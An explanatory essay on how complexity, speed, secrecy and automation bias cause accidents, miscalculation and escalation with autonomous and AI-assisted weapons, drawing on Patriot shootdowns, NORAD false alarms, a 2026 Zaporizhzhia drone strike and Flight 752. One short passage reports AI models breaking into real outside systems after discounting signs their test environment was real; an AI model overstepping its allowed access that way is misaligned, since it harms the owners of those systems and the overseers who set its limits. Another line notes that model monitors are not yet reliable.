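# How complexity, speed, secrecy and automation bias cause military accidents and miscalculation with autonomous systems

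## What counts as an accident, a miscalculation and an unintended escalation

Armed forces use software to find, identify and attack targets, and some of their weapons can do all three without waiting for a person's approval. Like all military equipment, these systems sometimes fail. Since at least the mid-2010s, researchers in security studies have worried that such a failure could start or widen a fight between states when neither government wanted one. They name five conditions that make this more likely: the systems are too complex for their users to predict, people have too little time to check them, states keep them secret, supervisors trust them too much, and rivals who fear falling behind put them into service early.

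Accidents, miscalculation and unintended escalation are safety concerns. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, Scharre (2016) assumed a weapon that does its job lawfully under most conditions and asked what happens when it fails. He set aside two objections common in writing on autonomous weapons, that the weapons break the laws of war and that it is wrong to leave a decision to kill to a machine.

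### The systems at issue

Warships have carried such weapons for decades. A close-in weapon system is a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds of their flight. In automatic mode, the gun's computer selects the target and opens fire while a sailor watches and can stop it. Horowitz (2016), a political scientist, counted these guns among the few weapons that already worked on their own under human supervision. They have an automatic mode because a sailor who had to approve each shot would often approve it too late. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), allows for this by exempting some supervised systems from the senior review that new autonomous weapons otherwise need. The exemption covers systems that target equipment rather than people and protect a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attack.

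Most drones are still far from working alone. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in Ukraine it typically takes three to six people to get one first-person-view drone to its target: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. They depend on a radio link to the drone. When jamming or a hill blocks the link, most drones fall or drift away. That is the appeal of software that lets a drone carry on by itself, steer without satellite navigation, recognise a target and dive at it.

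Partial autonomy, such as automatic target recognition, is already routine in Ukraine. How far full autonomy exists is less clear. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone that can plan an entire mission by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but it also says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are consistent if "fully autonomous" describes a drone that can finish an attack alone without having planned it. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

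Other systems carry no explosive. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends identifications, targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now combines video from drones, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send in through chatbots. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a programme of record in March 2026, came out of American intelligence and targeting work. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include targeting software once it can select and attack targets without an operator, which CSIS expects soon. The proposal has some merit, since a false target on a screen can lead to the same damage as a faulty drone. But as long as a person has to accept the recommendation, that person has a chance to catch an error before an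 attack, and much of the dispute is about how effective that check is.

### Who can stop the machine

Scharre distinguishes three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval before each action. With a human on the loop, it continues unless somebody stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can watch it or step in, and its owner learns only afterwards how it performed.

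Safety depends on how long it takes a person to correct a system after it starts to go wrong. A person in the loop who spots the fault can refuse the next action. A supervisor on the loop has to notice the fault, understand it and get an order through while the weapon keeps operating. In Scharre's extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

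The American definitions are slightly different. They count a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor on the loop can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to attack only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of that model" does not. The same drone is therefore autonomous if its crew sends it to hunt for tanks in a valley, and semi-autonomous if they send it after three tanks they have already picked out. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate these terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons.

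The directive's wording may also change. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, and asked what would offset those risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### One border incident in three versions

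Discussions of this subject need separate terms for what happened to the victims, what someone decided and how the conflict changed, because the three are easily confused.

An accident is harm that nobody in the responsible chain of command intended and that results from a failure of machines, people or their interaction. A miscalculation is a deliberate decision based on a false belief about the facts, the other side's intentions or one's own systems. Escalation means that a conflict widens or intensifies past a limit that at least one side takes seriously. Unintended escalation can be accidental, when it comes from an event that no leader chose, or inadvertent, when it comes from a deliberate act that the other side found more provocative than those who chose it expected. Sacks (2023) makes the same distinction in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*.

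Suppose two states face each other across a disputed river. The northern state patrols it with armed drones, and one night one of them kills four southern soldiers beside a truck.

In the first version the drone malfunctions. Jamming cuts its radio link, it drifts over the river, and its software mistakes the truck for a rocket launcher, a type of target it was sent to attack. The deaths are an accident because the drone's own commanders did not intend them, and they would still be an accident if the southern army had done the jamming. The American directive lists jamming, decoys and enemy hacking among the causes of failure, along with human error and bad code. If the southern generals now shell the drone base because they believe the north ordered the strike, they have miscalculated. If the fighting then spreads, the escalation is accidental, even though the shelling was deliberate.

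In the second version every drone works. Southern soldiers are mending a road on their own bank, but a decision-support system that merges radar and camera feeds reports that southern armour is crossing the river. The northern commander believes the report and, as her government's orders allow, sends a drone to attack. The strike is a miscalculation because she ordered it deliberately, on a false belief about the facts. The soldiers' deaths are also an accident, because she meant to hit invaders and there were none. If fighting follows, the escalation is inadvertent, because she chose the strike but expected the south to see it as an answer to its own attack. The south has attacked nobody, so it sees the strike as the start of a war.

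In the third version, the report is true. The soldiers have crossed, the commander knows exactly whom she is hitting, and her government approves. Both expect the south to treat the strike as rough border policing and pull back. But the south considers the far bank its own territory, and its leaders fire rockets in response to what they regard as an invasion. Nothing malfunctioned, and the commander had every fact on the ground right, but she misjudged how the south would react. This is a miscalculation and an inadvertent escalation, but it involves no accident.

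Both kinds of escalation have happened. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw their first use in the conflict as a major escalation.

These categories overlap only in part. A local officer who attacks without authority can set off an accidental escalation even though he intended all the harm he did, and many accidents cause no escalation. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), accordingly lists miscalculation and escalation as separate risks. She treats malfunctions as a possible cause of both.

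### The claim in four steps

With these terms the causal claim is short:

1. A system errs: it attacks the wrong target or reports something false.
2. Nobody corrects the error in time.
3. The other side misreads the result, typically by taking a fault for an order.
4. The other side responds with force.

Complexity contributes to the first step because nobody can test a complicated system against every situation it will meet. The theory of normal accidents holds that some failures in complex, tightly coupled systems are unavoidable. Complexity also contributes to the second step by making systems harder to understand. An operator who cannot tell why a system gave an output will struggle to tell that the output is wrong.

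Speed and automation bias mainly affect the second step. When a system is very fast, its supervisor has no time to intervene. Automation bias is the tendency to follow, or wait for, an automated output without checking it as much as its reliability warrants, so a supervisor who has time to intervene may still let the error pass. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) concluded that teaming people with machines would not by itself be enough to prevent unintended harm.

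Secrecy matters mainly at the third step. A government that knows little about how its rival's drones behave has little basis for judging whether one that kills its soldiers did so by accident. Sacks adds that secret development makes it hard to tell whether a system is for attack or for defence. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military publication, argues that people are more likely to see errors as intentional when tension is already high. It gives the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Washington insisted that it was a mistake, but Iran's leaders called it deliberate.

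Before the first step, the fear of falling behind pushes states to field systems that they have not finished testing. It also affects the third step through the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. A government that already feels threatened by its rival's weapons will be quicker to believe the worst of them.

Because the steps form a chain, the chance of a clash is the chance of an error multiplied by the chance that each later step also goes wrong. To use invented figures, if one error in ten escapes correction, the other side misreads one in ten of those, and one misreading in ten brings an armed reply, then a thousand errors produce one clash on average. The number of clashes also depends on the number of errors, which could be large. Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, although a stray strike is less likely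 to start a new conflict there because the war is already under way. A crisis can also raise the chance of failure at several steps at once, because it shortens the time for correction and makes each side more suspicious.

Critics dispute the third and fourth steps most. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), excerpted from a *Foreign Affairs* article, argues that wars no policymaker authorised are rare and that leaders often hold back when provoked. American leaders did so in 1962, when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis. Iran and the United States did not go to war after the loss of the airliner in 1988. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose war games the essay in The Forge describes, found that militaries retaliate less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. His finding does not cover the situation in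 the causal claim, where a drone is the attacker and may kill people.

The critics are mostly talking about wars, but for the claim to hold, the outcome need only be a clash, meaning an exchange of fire that grew out of something no government intended. The rarity of accidental wars is little evidence of how often such clashes occur. The fourth step can also happen without the third, since a government that knows the strike was a malfunction can still hit back because its soldiers are dead and its public is watching.

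## Complexity and opacity as causes of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, better engineering cannot remove the errors that start the causal chain. If it could, the later steps would matter much less. Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984, and applied it to chemical works, aircraft, ships and dams. Much of the writing on accidents with military software still starts from his theory.

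### Perrow's argument

Perrow began from the fact that everything fails sometimes. Seals leak, people leave valves shut, and designers overlook some situations. A single failure seldom does much harm, because something else usually makes up for it, but the danger comes when several small failures combine.

How failures can combine depends on what Perrow called interactive complexity. On an assembly line, a jam at one station holds up the next, and everyone can see why. In a reactor, parts with unrelated jobs share pipes, power supplies and rooms, so a fault in one can disrupt another that seems unrelated. The operators then see readings that make no sense together.

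Scharre retells Perrow's account of Three Mile Island. A seal leaked in the cooling system, and moisture reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed on their line, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down. Leftover heat raised the pressure, and a relief valve opened as designed but did not close again, and its indicator light also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. By then a third of the water in the core had escaped.

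Perrow's other condition is tight coupling, which leaves no slack between one failure and the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if two departments book the same hall, they have days to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers know fairly well what can go wrong with it and can prepare. Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, partly because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. As the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing*, small mishaps that spread fast require central authority, while puzzling ones require people on the spot who understand the system and are free to act.

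Each safety device added to prevent accidents also adds parts that can fail, links parts that used to be separate and gives the operators one more thing to watch. The relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Perrow expected such devices to help a great deal, but he thought that for some systems they would never help enough.

In this theory, accidents are "inevitable" partly because even a small risk adds up over many uses. If each use of a system carries a chance p of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and two million uses, that comes to about 86 per cent. The same is true of anything with a risk above zero, so the more important part of the claim is that nobody knows p beforehand, because the accidents that matter come from combinations of events that nobody thought to list. A complex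 weapon can therefore pass every test while its engineers still have little idea how often it will fail.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations, including aircraft carriers, that by Perrow's reasoning should have had far more accidents than they did. Jets land a minute or so apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel, bombs and very young sailors, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to overlapping checks, constant practice, open reporting of mistakes and an unusual system of authority. Orders follow rank in routine work, but when something goes wrong, the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt landings. If the researchers are right, an organisation can meet both of Perrow's conflicting demands by switching between these two ways of making decisions.

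Nuclear submarines are the other standard example. After USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy began certifying every part and repair that keeps the sea out. It has not lost a submarine certified under that programme.

The two theories are hard to test against each other, because a follower of Perrow can always reply to a good safety record that the accident has not happened yet. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, addressed this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of US nuclear forces for near misses. High reliability theory should do well there, because these forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident.

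He found many, and some began with a safeguard. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber circling there to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that if commanders lost contact with Thule, they could tell an attack from a broken cable. If the plane had hit the base, the radar and the bomber could have gone silent together, as they would in an attack.

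False alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) followed the same pattern. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The apparent attack came from training data that had got into the live warning system. According to Ding, this coincided with a momentary circuit failure at a ground station, a combination that would have been hard to foresee.

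On 3 June 1980 warning displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that changed at random, and bomber crews started their engines. It happened again three days later. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a communications device. The device constantly sent test messages to prove that the lines were working. These messages had the same layout as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, which caused an alarm that would not have happened without the test messages.

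Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Safety devices had interacted in ways their designers missed, and units had learned less from near misses than high reliability theory predicts, partly because they wanted to protect their reputations. A defender of high reliability theory could answer that the alarms never led to a launch. Both sides are partly right, since the alarms arose as Perrow would expect but ended harmlessly because officers had a few minutes to check other sensors.

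An autonomous weapon may have neither. The carrier's method also depends on people who work with their equipment every day and can stop it at once, but a drone out of radio contact has no such person. Ding adds that in many of the military operations in these studies, such as flying outside combat, safety did not have to compete with other aims. In combat, a crew may die if it waits until it is sure.

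### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Scharre cites the Patriot's record in the invasion of Iraq as evidence that weapons have normal accidents too. The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a ground radar, a control station and missile launchers. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects, and operators see the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Patriots' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no orders to fight aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

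At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

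The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without it. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and had little information about other aircraft. The routes for returning aircraft were planned without regard to the Patriots' positions.

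The board added that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found the crew had followed their rules and had not been negligent.

Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar, without killing anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

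Accounts of that third incident differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's version, in which one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which entered it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The two reports reinforced each other, and the centre ordered two launches. In Scharre's version, which draws on correspondence with an Army researcher, the missile on the screen was a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. An operator switched the battery from standby to ready so that it could respond, without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptor then hit the F/A-18 for reasons that investigators could not establish.

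In both accounts the crew believed in a missile that did not exist, but the accounts disagree about whether anyone gave an order to fire. If Central Command is right, the second battery was a safeguard that made things worse, because it repeated the first battery's error and so appeared to confirm it. If Scharre is right, the crew did not understand what their switch would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that the air-defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. It recommended giving operators more control. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's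 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air had declined.

This record looks much worse when errors are measured against firings rather than sightings of friendly aircraft. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot batteries, so the Defense Science Board estimated that there could have been millions of such sightings. Two mistaken shootdowns among millions of sightings would be a tiny error rate. But American Patriots fired in only 11 engagements, and as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, two of those hit friendly aircraft. Real targets were so rare that even a tiny error rate among friendly aircraft produced a large share of the firings. On a tense peacetime border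 with no real attacks, every firing would be a mistake.

### How armed forces buy and update software

The F/A-18 incident fits Perrow's theory reasonably well. Ding accepts that pulses from several Patriot radars could create false missile tracks when the radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, and that this would have been hard to discover beforehand. The loss of the Tornado fits less well because, although some of the faults behind it came together by chance, the most important ones were already known. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, found that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and the Army had not taught crews about it.

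Ding attributes this to the way armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall model, officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds to them, and the people who will use the product first see it near the end, when the basic design is too expensive to change. This leads to accidents because screens and controls confuse people in combat, developers miss dangers that a user would have spotted, and programmes go ahead even when tests reveal a danger. Hawley told Ding that on one early Patriot control panel "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", and that the Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money.

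Ding's clearest case is another Patriot failure, from 1991, when a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A 1992 General Accounting Office report, quoted in an AI Incident Database article, traced the failure to a tracking calculation that became less accurate the longer the computer ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which binary cannot represent exactly, so each tick added a tiny error. After 100 hours the errors added up to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction. They had not hurried to install it because they did not expect anyone to run a battery for so long without restarting it, although the soldiers who used the batteries knew that this happened.

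He finds the same pattern in the design of the USS Vincennes's combat system and in the destroyer John S. McCain, which turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The contractor had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's own experts on such controls. The captain did not understand some of the automation and preferred to run it in a backup mode that removed safeguards. High reliability theory generally considers it a strength when an organisation's experienced people work around the rules, but on the McCain this helped cause the collision.

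Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops its products in short cycles with the people who use them. Its planning tool ran the evacuation flights from Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

Ding's argument explains the neglected warnings better than Perrow's does, but its evidence has limits, most of which Ding acknowledges. All four main cases are American. Kessel Run succeeded on a single mission, with a scheduling tool that could strand an aircraft but not shoot one down. Frequent updates also carry a risk, because each one changes the system crews have learned and may create new interactions. Ding doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command. He also does not reject Perrow's theory, and argues that bad purchasing is often why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled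 systems.

### What machine learning adds

The Patriot followed rules that people had written, so a board of inquiry could read its criteria and call them too broad. A neural network, by contrast, is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's answers match the labels on thousands of example images. The developers choose the examples and the goal, but they do not write the rule that connects a picture with the word "tank" and cannot look it up afterwards.

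Scharre cites industry figures of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code in ordinary software, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those low rates, the more than 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. A programmer can find the line that contains an error and correct it, but a neural network that misclassifies a tractor as a tank has no faulty line to correct. Its developers can add tractors to the training examples and train it again, but that changes numbers throughout the network and may spoil answers that used to be right.

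Testing also proves less than it seems to. A score of 99 per cent on pictures like those in training is good evidence of how a network will handle similar pictures, but poor evidence of how it will handle the same vehicles under snow, in smoke or with an anti-drone cage welded on top. The network will usually give an answer anyway, often with great confidence. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed image-recognition networks pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals and everyday objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The researchers had searched for such pictures, so the result does not mean that a drone will often meet one by chance.

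Enemies can also search for ways to make a weapon fail. Scharre points out that everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon always has opponents who want it to fail. They can break into its software, send it false data or exploit the way it behaves, which he calls behavioural hacking. This makes average error rates less useful, because once an enemy discovers a pattern that would normally confuse a targeting system once in a million encounters, it may put that pattern on the roof of every truck within a week.

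Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, the computers on all of them shut down as they crossed the international date line, a situation nobody had thought to test. Human error is more varied, so thousands of soldiers will rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose each of a thousand drones has a one in a thousand chance of attacking the wrong target on a given night. If their errors are independent, there will be about one wrong attack a night. If they all share the same flaw and meet the same conditions, years may pass without a wrong attack before all thousand attack the wrong targets on the same night. The average is the same, but the other side would find it hard to believe that the mass attack was a malfunction.

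The damage also depends on how far and how long a weapon can search. Scharre compares three weapons that could all carry the same flawed software for recognising radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already chosen. An Israeli Harpy can circle over a wide area for two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it hits its first target. A reusable drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and hit several wrong targets in one flight.

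Finally, a force can test its drones against one another but not against the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its drones' software secret and changes it. The first real test of how the two sides' systems react to each other comes in a confrontation, much as rival trading programs met in the stock market's flash crash of May 2010. The interaction can go wrong even if neither side has made an error.

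Interpretability research, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, does not yet solve these problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would turn to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

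That research concerns large language models. The image-recognition networks on drones are much smaller, and researchers can often show which parts of a picture led to a given answer. They might discover, for instance, that a network recognises tanks partly by the mud around them. But they cannot list all the pictures on which the network will fail, and a commander about to launch a drone needs that list more than an explanation of the last mistake.

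### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a weapon of this kind apparently killed civilians for the first time on record. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times, 24 August), reports that a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

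Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular station and then find its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly strong. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report, the drone flew in a group of about six that had cameras but no antennas and gave off no radio signals. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Officials said the computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used to navigate and the types of target it had learned to recognise.

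Nearly all of this comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

The case is of limited use as a test of the theory. The drone flew into a wall, as drones with human pilots also do, rather than mistaking people for propane tanks. One of Kramer's experts said that its makers had trained it in virtual reality, so a real street may have differed from the training in some way that mattered, but nobody has shown that it did. It is also doubtful that the deaths were an accident in the sense used here, because whoever sends an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can expect to kill people there, and local air-defence officers say that Russia had been choosing such targets for its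 trials. The label "autonomous" is open to argument under the American definitions, since the operators had selected the station and left the drone to pick the spot.

The strike shows that a force can use a few hundred dollars' worth of hardware to build a weapon that picks its own aiming point, and can test it over a city. It also shows how little an investigation may explain. The Ukrainians had the computer, the images and the list of targets, but no published account explains why the drone failed to clear the building. Some experts told Kramer that weapons with such software are still safer than artillery shells, which cannot detect what they are about to hit. That may be true of each weapon individually, but thousands of them could share the same flaw.

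Cybersecurity tests in 2026 produced a better example of separate failures combining. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

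## Speed and the loss of time to correct errors

In 1979, officers at NORAD had the few minutes they needed to establish that the attack on their screens was false. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. People can correct an error only before it does its damage, so many writers on military AI expect faster systems to cause more accidents. They may use "speed" to mean a fast weapon, a fast computer or a fast pace of decisions, and not all of these leave people with less time.

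### Fast weapons, fast computers and fast commanders

When a missile is flying towards a ship, the captain has only until it arrives to respond and cannot extend that time. The attacker chose to build and fire the missile, but for the defender this kind of speed is a constraint imposed by the technology.

A fast computer detects and classifies objects sooner than a person could. Bruce Jette, a US Army acquisition official, said of a targeting system for tanks, "It's a lot faster than me." If software identifies an aircraft in one second instead of thirty, the crew gains 29 seconds to question the identification. The crew loses that time only if the machine also acts on the identification, or if a commander demands a faster decision because the identification came sooner.

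Commanders set the tempo, the pace at which a force makes decisions. In an offensive campaign, such as the American strikes on Iran in 2026, the attacker largely chooses how many targets to approve in a day. A bunker will still be there in an hour. A truck may drive off, but the attacker then misses an opportunity rather than losing a ship. Commanders who fear a faster rival can feel compelled to keep a high tempo, though they are still choosing it.

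Writers often don't distinguish time pressure imposed by an incoming attack from time pressure that armed forces create by choosing to act quickly. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) describes compressed decision cycles in which commanders have to act faster than experience or traditional methods allow, and lists missile defence, counter-drone operations and surveillance as settings where armed forces are adding AI. The description fits missile defence well, but it fits surveillance only if someone has decided to attack targets as soon as the cameras find them.

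### How many seconds a person gets

If a warship's radar stands 15 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile from the radar until it is about 25 kilometres away. This distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, it takes 25 seconds.

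The crew cannot spend all that time deciding what to do. Suppose the ship's interceptor must hit the missile at least 4 kilometres away, because debris from a closer hit could still strike the ship. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and that the radar and launcher need 10 seconds to track the target and fire. These three figures are invented to illustrate the calculation, since navies seldom publish the real ones.

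| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Missile's last 4 km, too close to intercept | −13 s | −4 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −4 s | −4 s |
| Reaction of radar and launcher | −10 s | −10 s |
| **Left for people** | **56 s** | **7 s** |

The second missile is a little over three times as fast, but it leaves people only an eighth of the time to decide, because the defence's own equipment works no faster. A crew that wants to be able to fire again after a miss has even less time, because it has to plan the first interception further out. If it plans that interception at, say, 8 kilometres, it has 39 seconds to decide against the slower missile. Against the faster one, the ship would be a second too late even if the crew took no time to decide.

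An officer with 56 seconds can repeat the IFF query, call another ship and ask whether any friendly aircraft are due, while an officer with seven can perhaps veto a launch that the computer has already prepared. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt and invent causes and intentions. By that standard, both crews have too little time. The one-minute threshold seems too round to be exact, and a practised crew can recognise a familiar situation much sooner, but crews are most likely to misidentify something when the situation is unfamiliar.

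Better equipment can extend the deadline. A radar aircraft flies high enough to see far beyond the ship's horizon. If it detects the missile at 100 kilometres and passes the track to the ship, then by the same calculation people have 306 seconds against the slower missile and 82 against the faster one.

Crews can also do much of their thinking before any missile appears. They can settle where friendly aircraft will fly, check that the IFF works and decide in what circumstances the ship may fire automatically. At least 30 countries had defences with a supervised automatic mode by 2015, according to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. With that mode, people make the decision earlier and under less pressure, but they have to predict what the system will encounter.

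### Flight 752

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of Major General Qassem Soleimani, and prepared for a counterattack. Its Revolutionary Guards had placed a mobile air-defence unit, a Russian-made SA-15, near Tehran's international airport. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from there at 6.12. The unit fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

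AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* excerpts Iran's final report, which attributed the loss of the airliner to an unanticipated error in identifying threats. According to Iran, an air defence crew moved their vehicle 100 metres at 4.54, after which its direction system was wrong by 105 degrees. The airliner, climbing away from the airport to the crew's south-east, therefore appeared to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission.

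The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls this sequence plausible but adds that Iran had produced no evidence for it. A separate Canadian forensic team, whose findings appear in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, used public sources and classified intelligence. Canada had lost 55 citizens and announced that it would seek reparations, so it was not a neutral party, but the team still accepted the main points of Iran's account. It thought the misalignment likely, found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and found no sign that anyone had ordered an attack on an airliner.

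It disagreed about who was at fault. The operator could still have used the target's apparent speed and climb as clues, since a wrong bearing affects neither, and his superiors had more information than he did. The unit had probably been working for about six hours, during which nine other flights left the airport. If the fault was present throughout, each would have appeared in the wrong place. Even if it began only with the move at 4.54, four airliners took off after that and before flight 752. Comparing any of them with the civilian radar picture would have exposed the 105-degree error.

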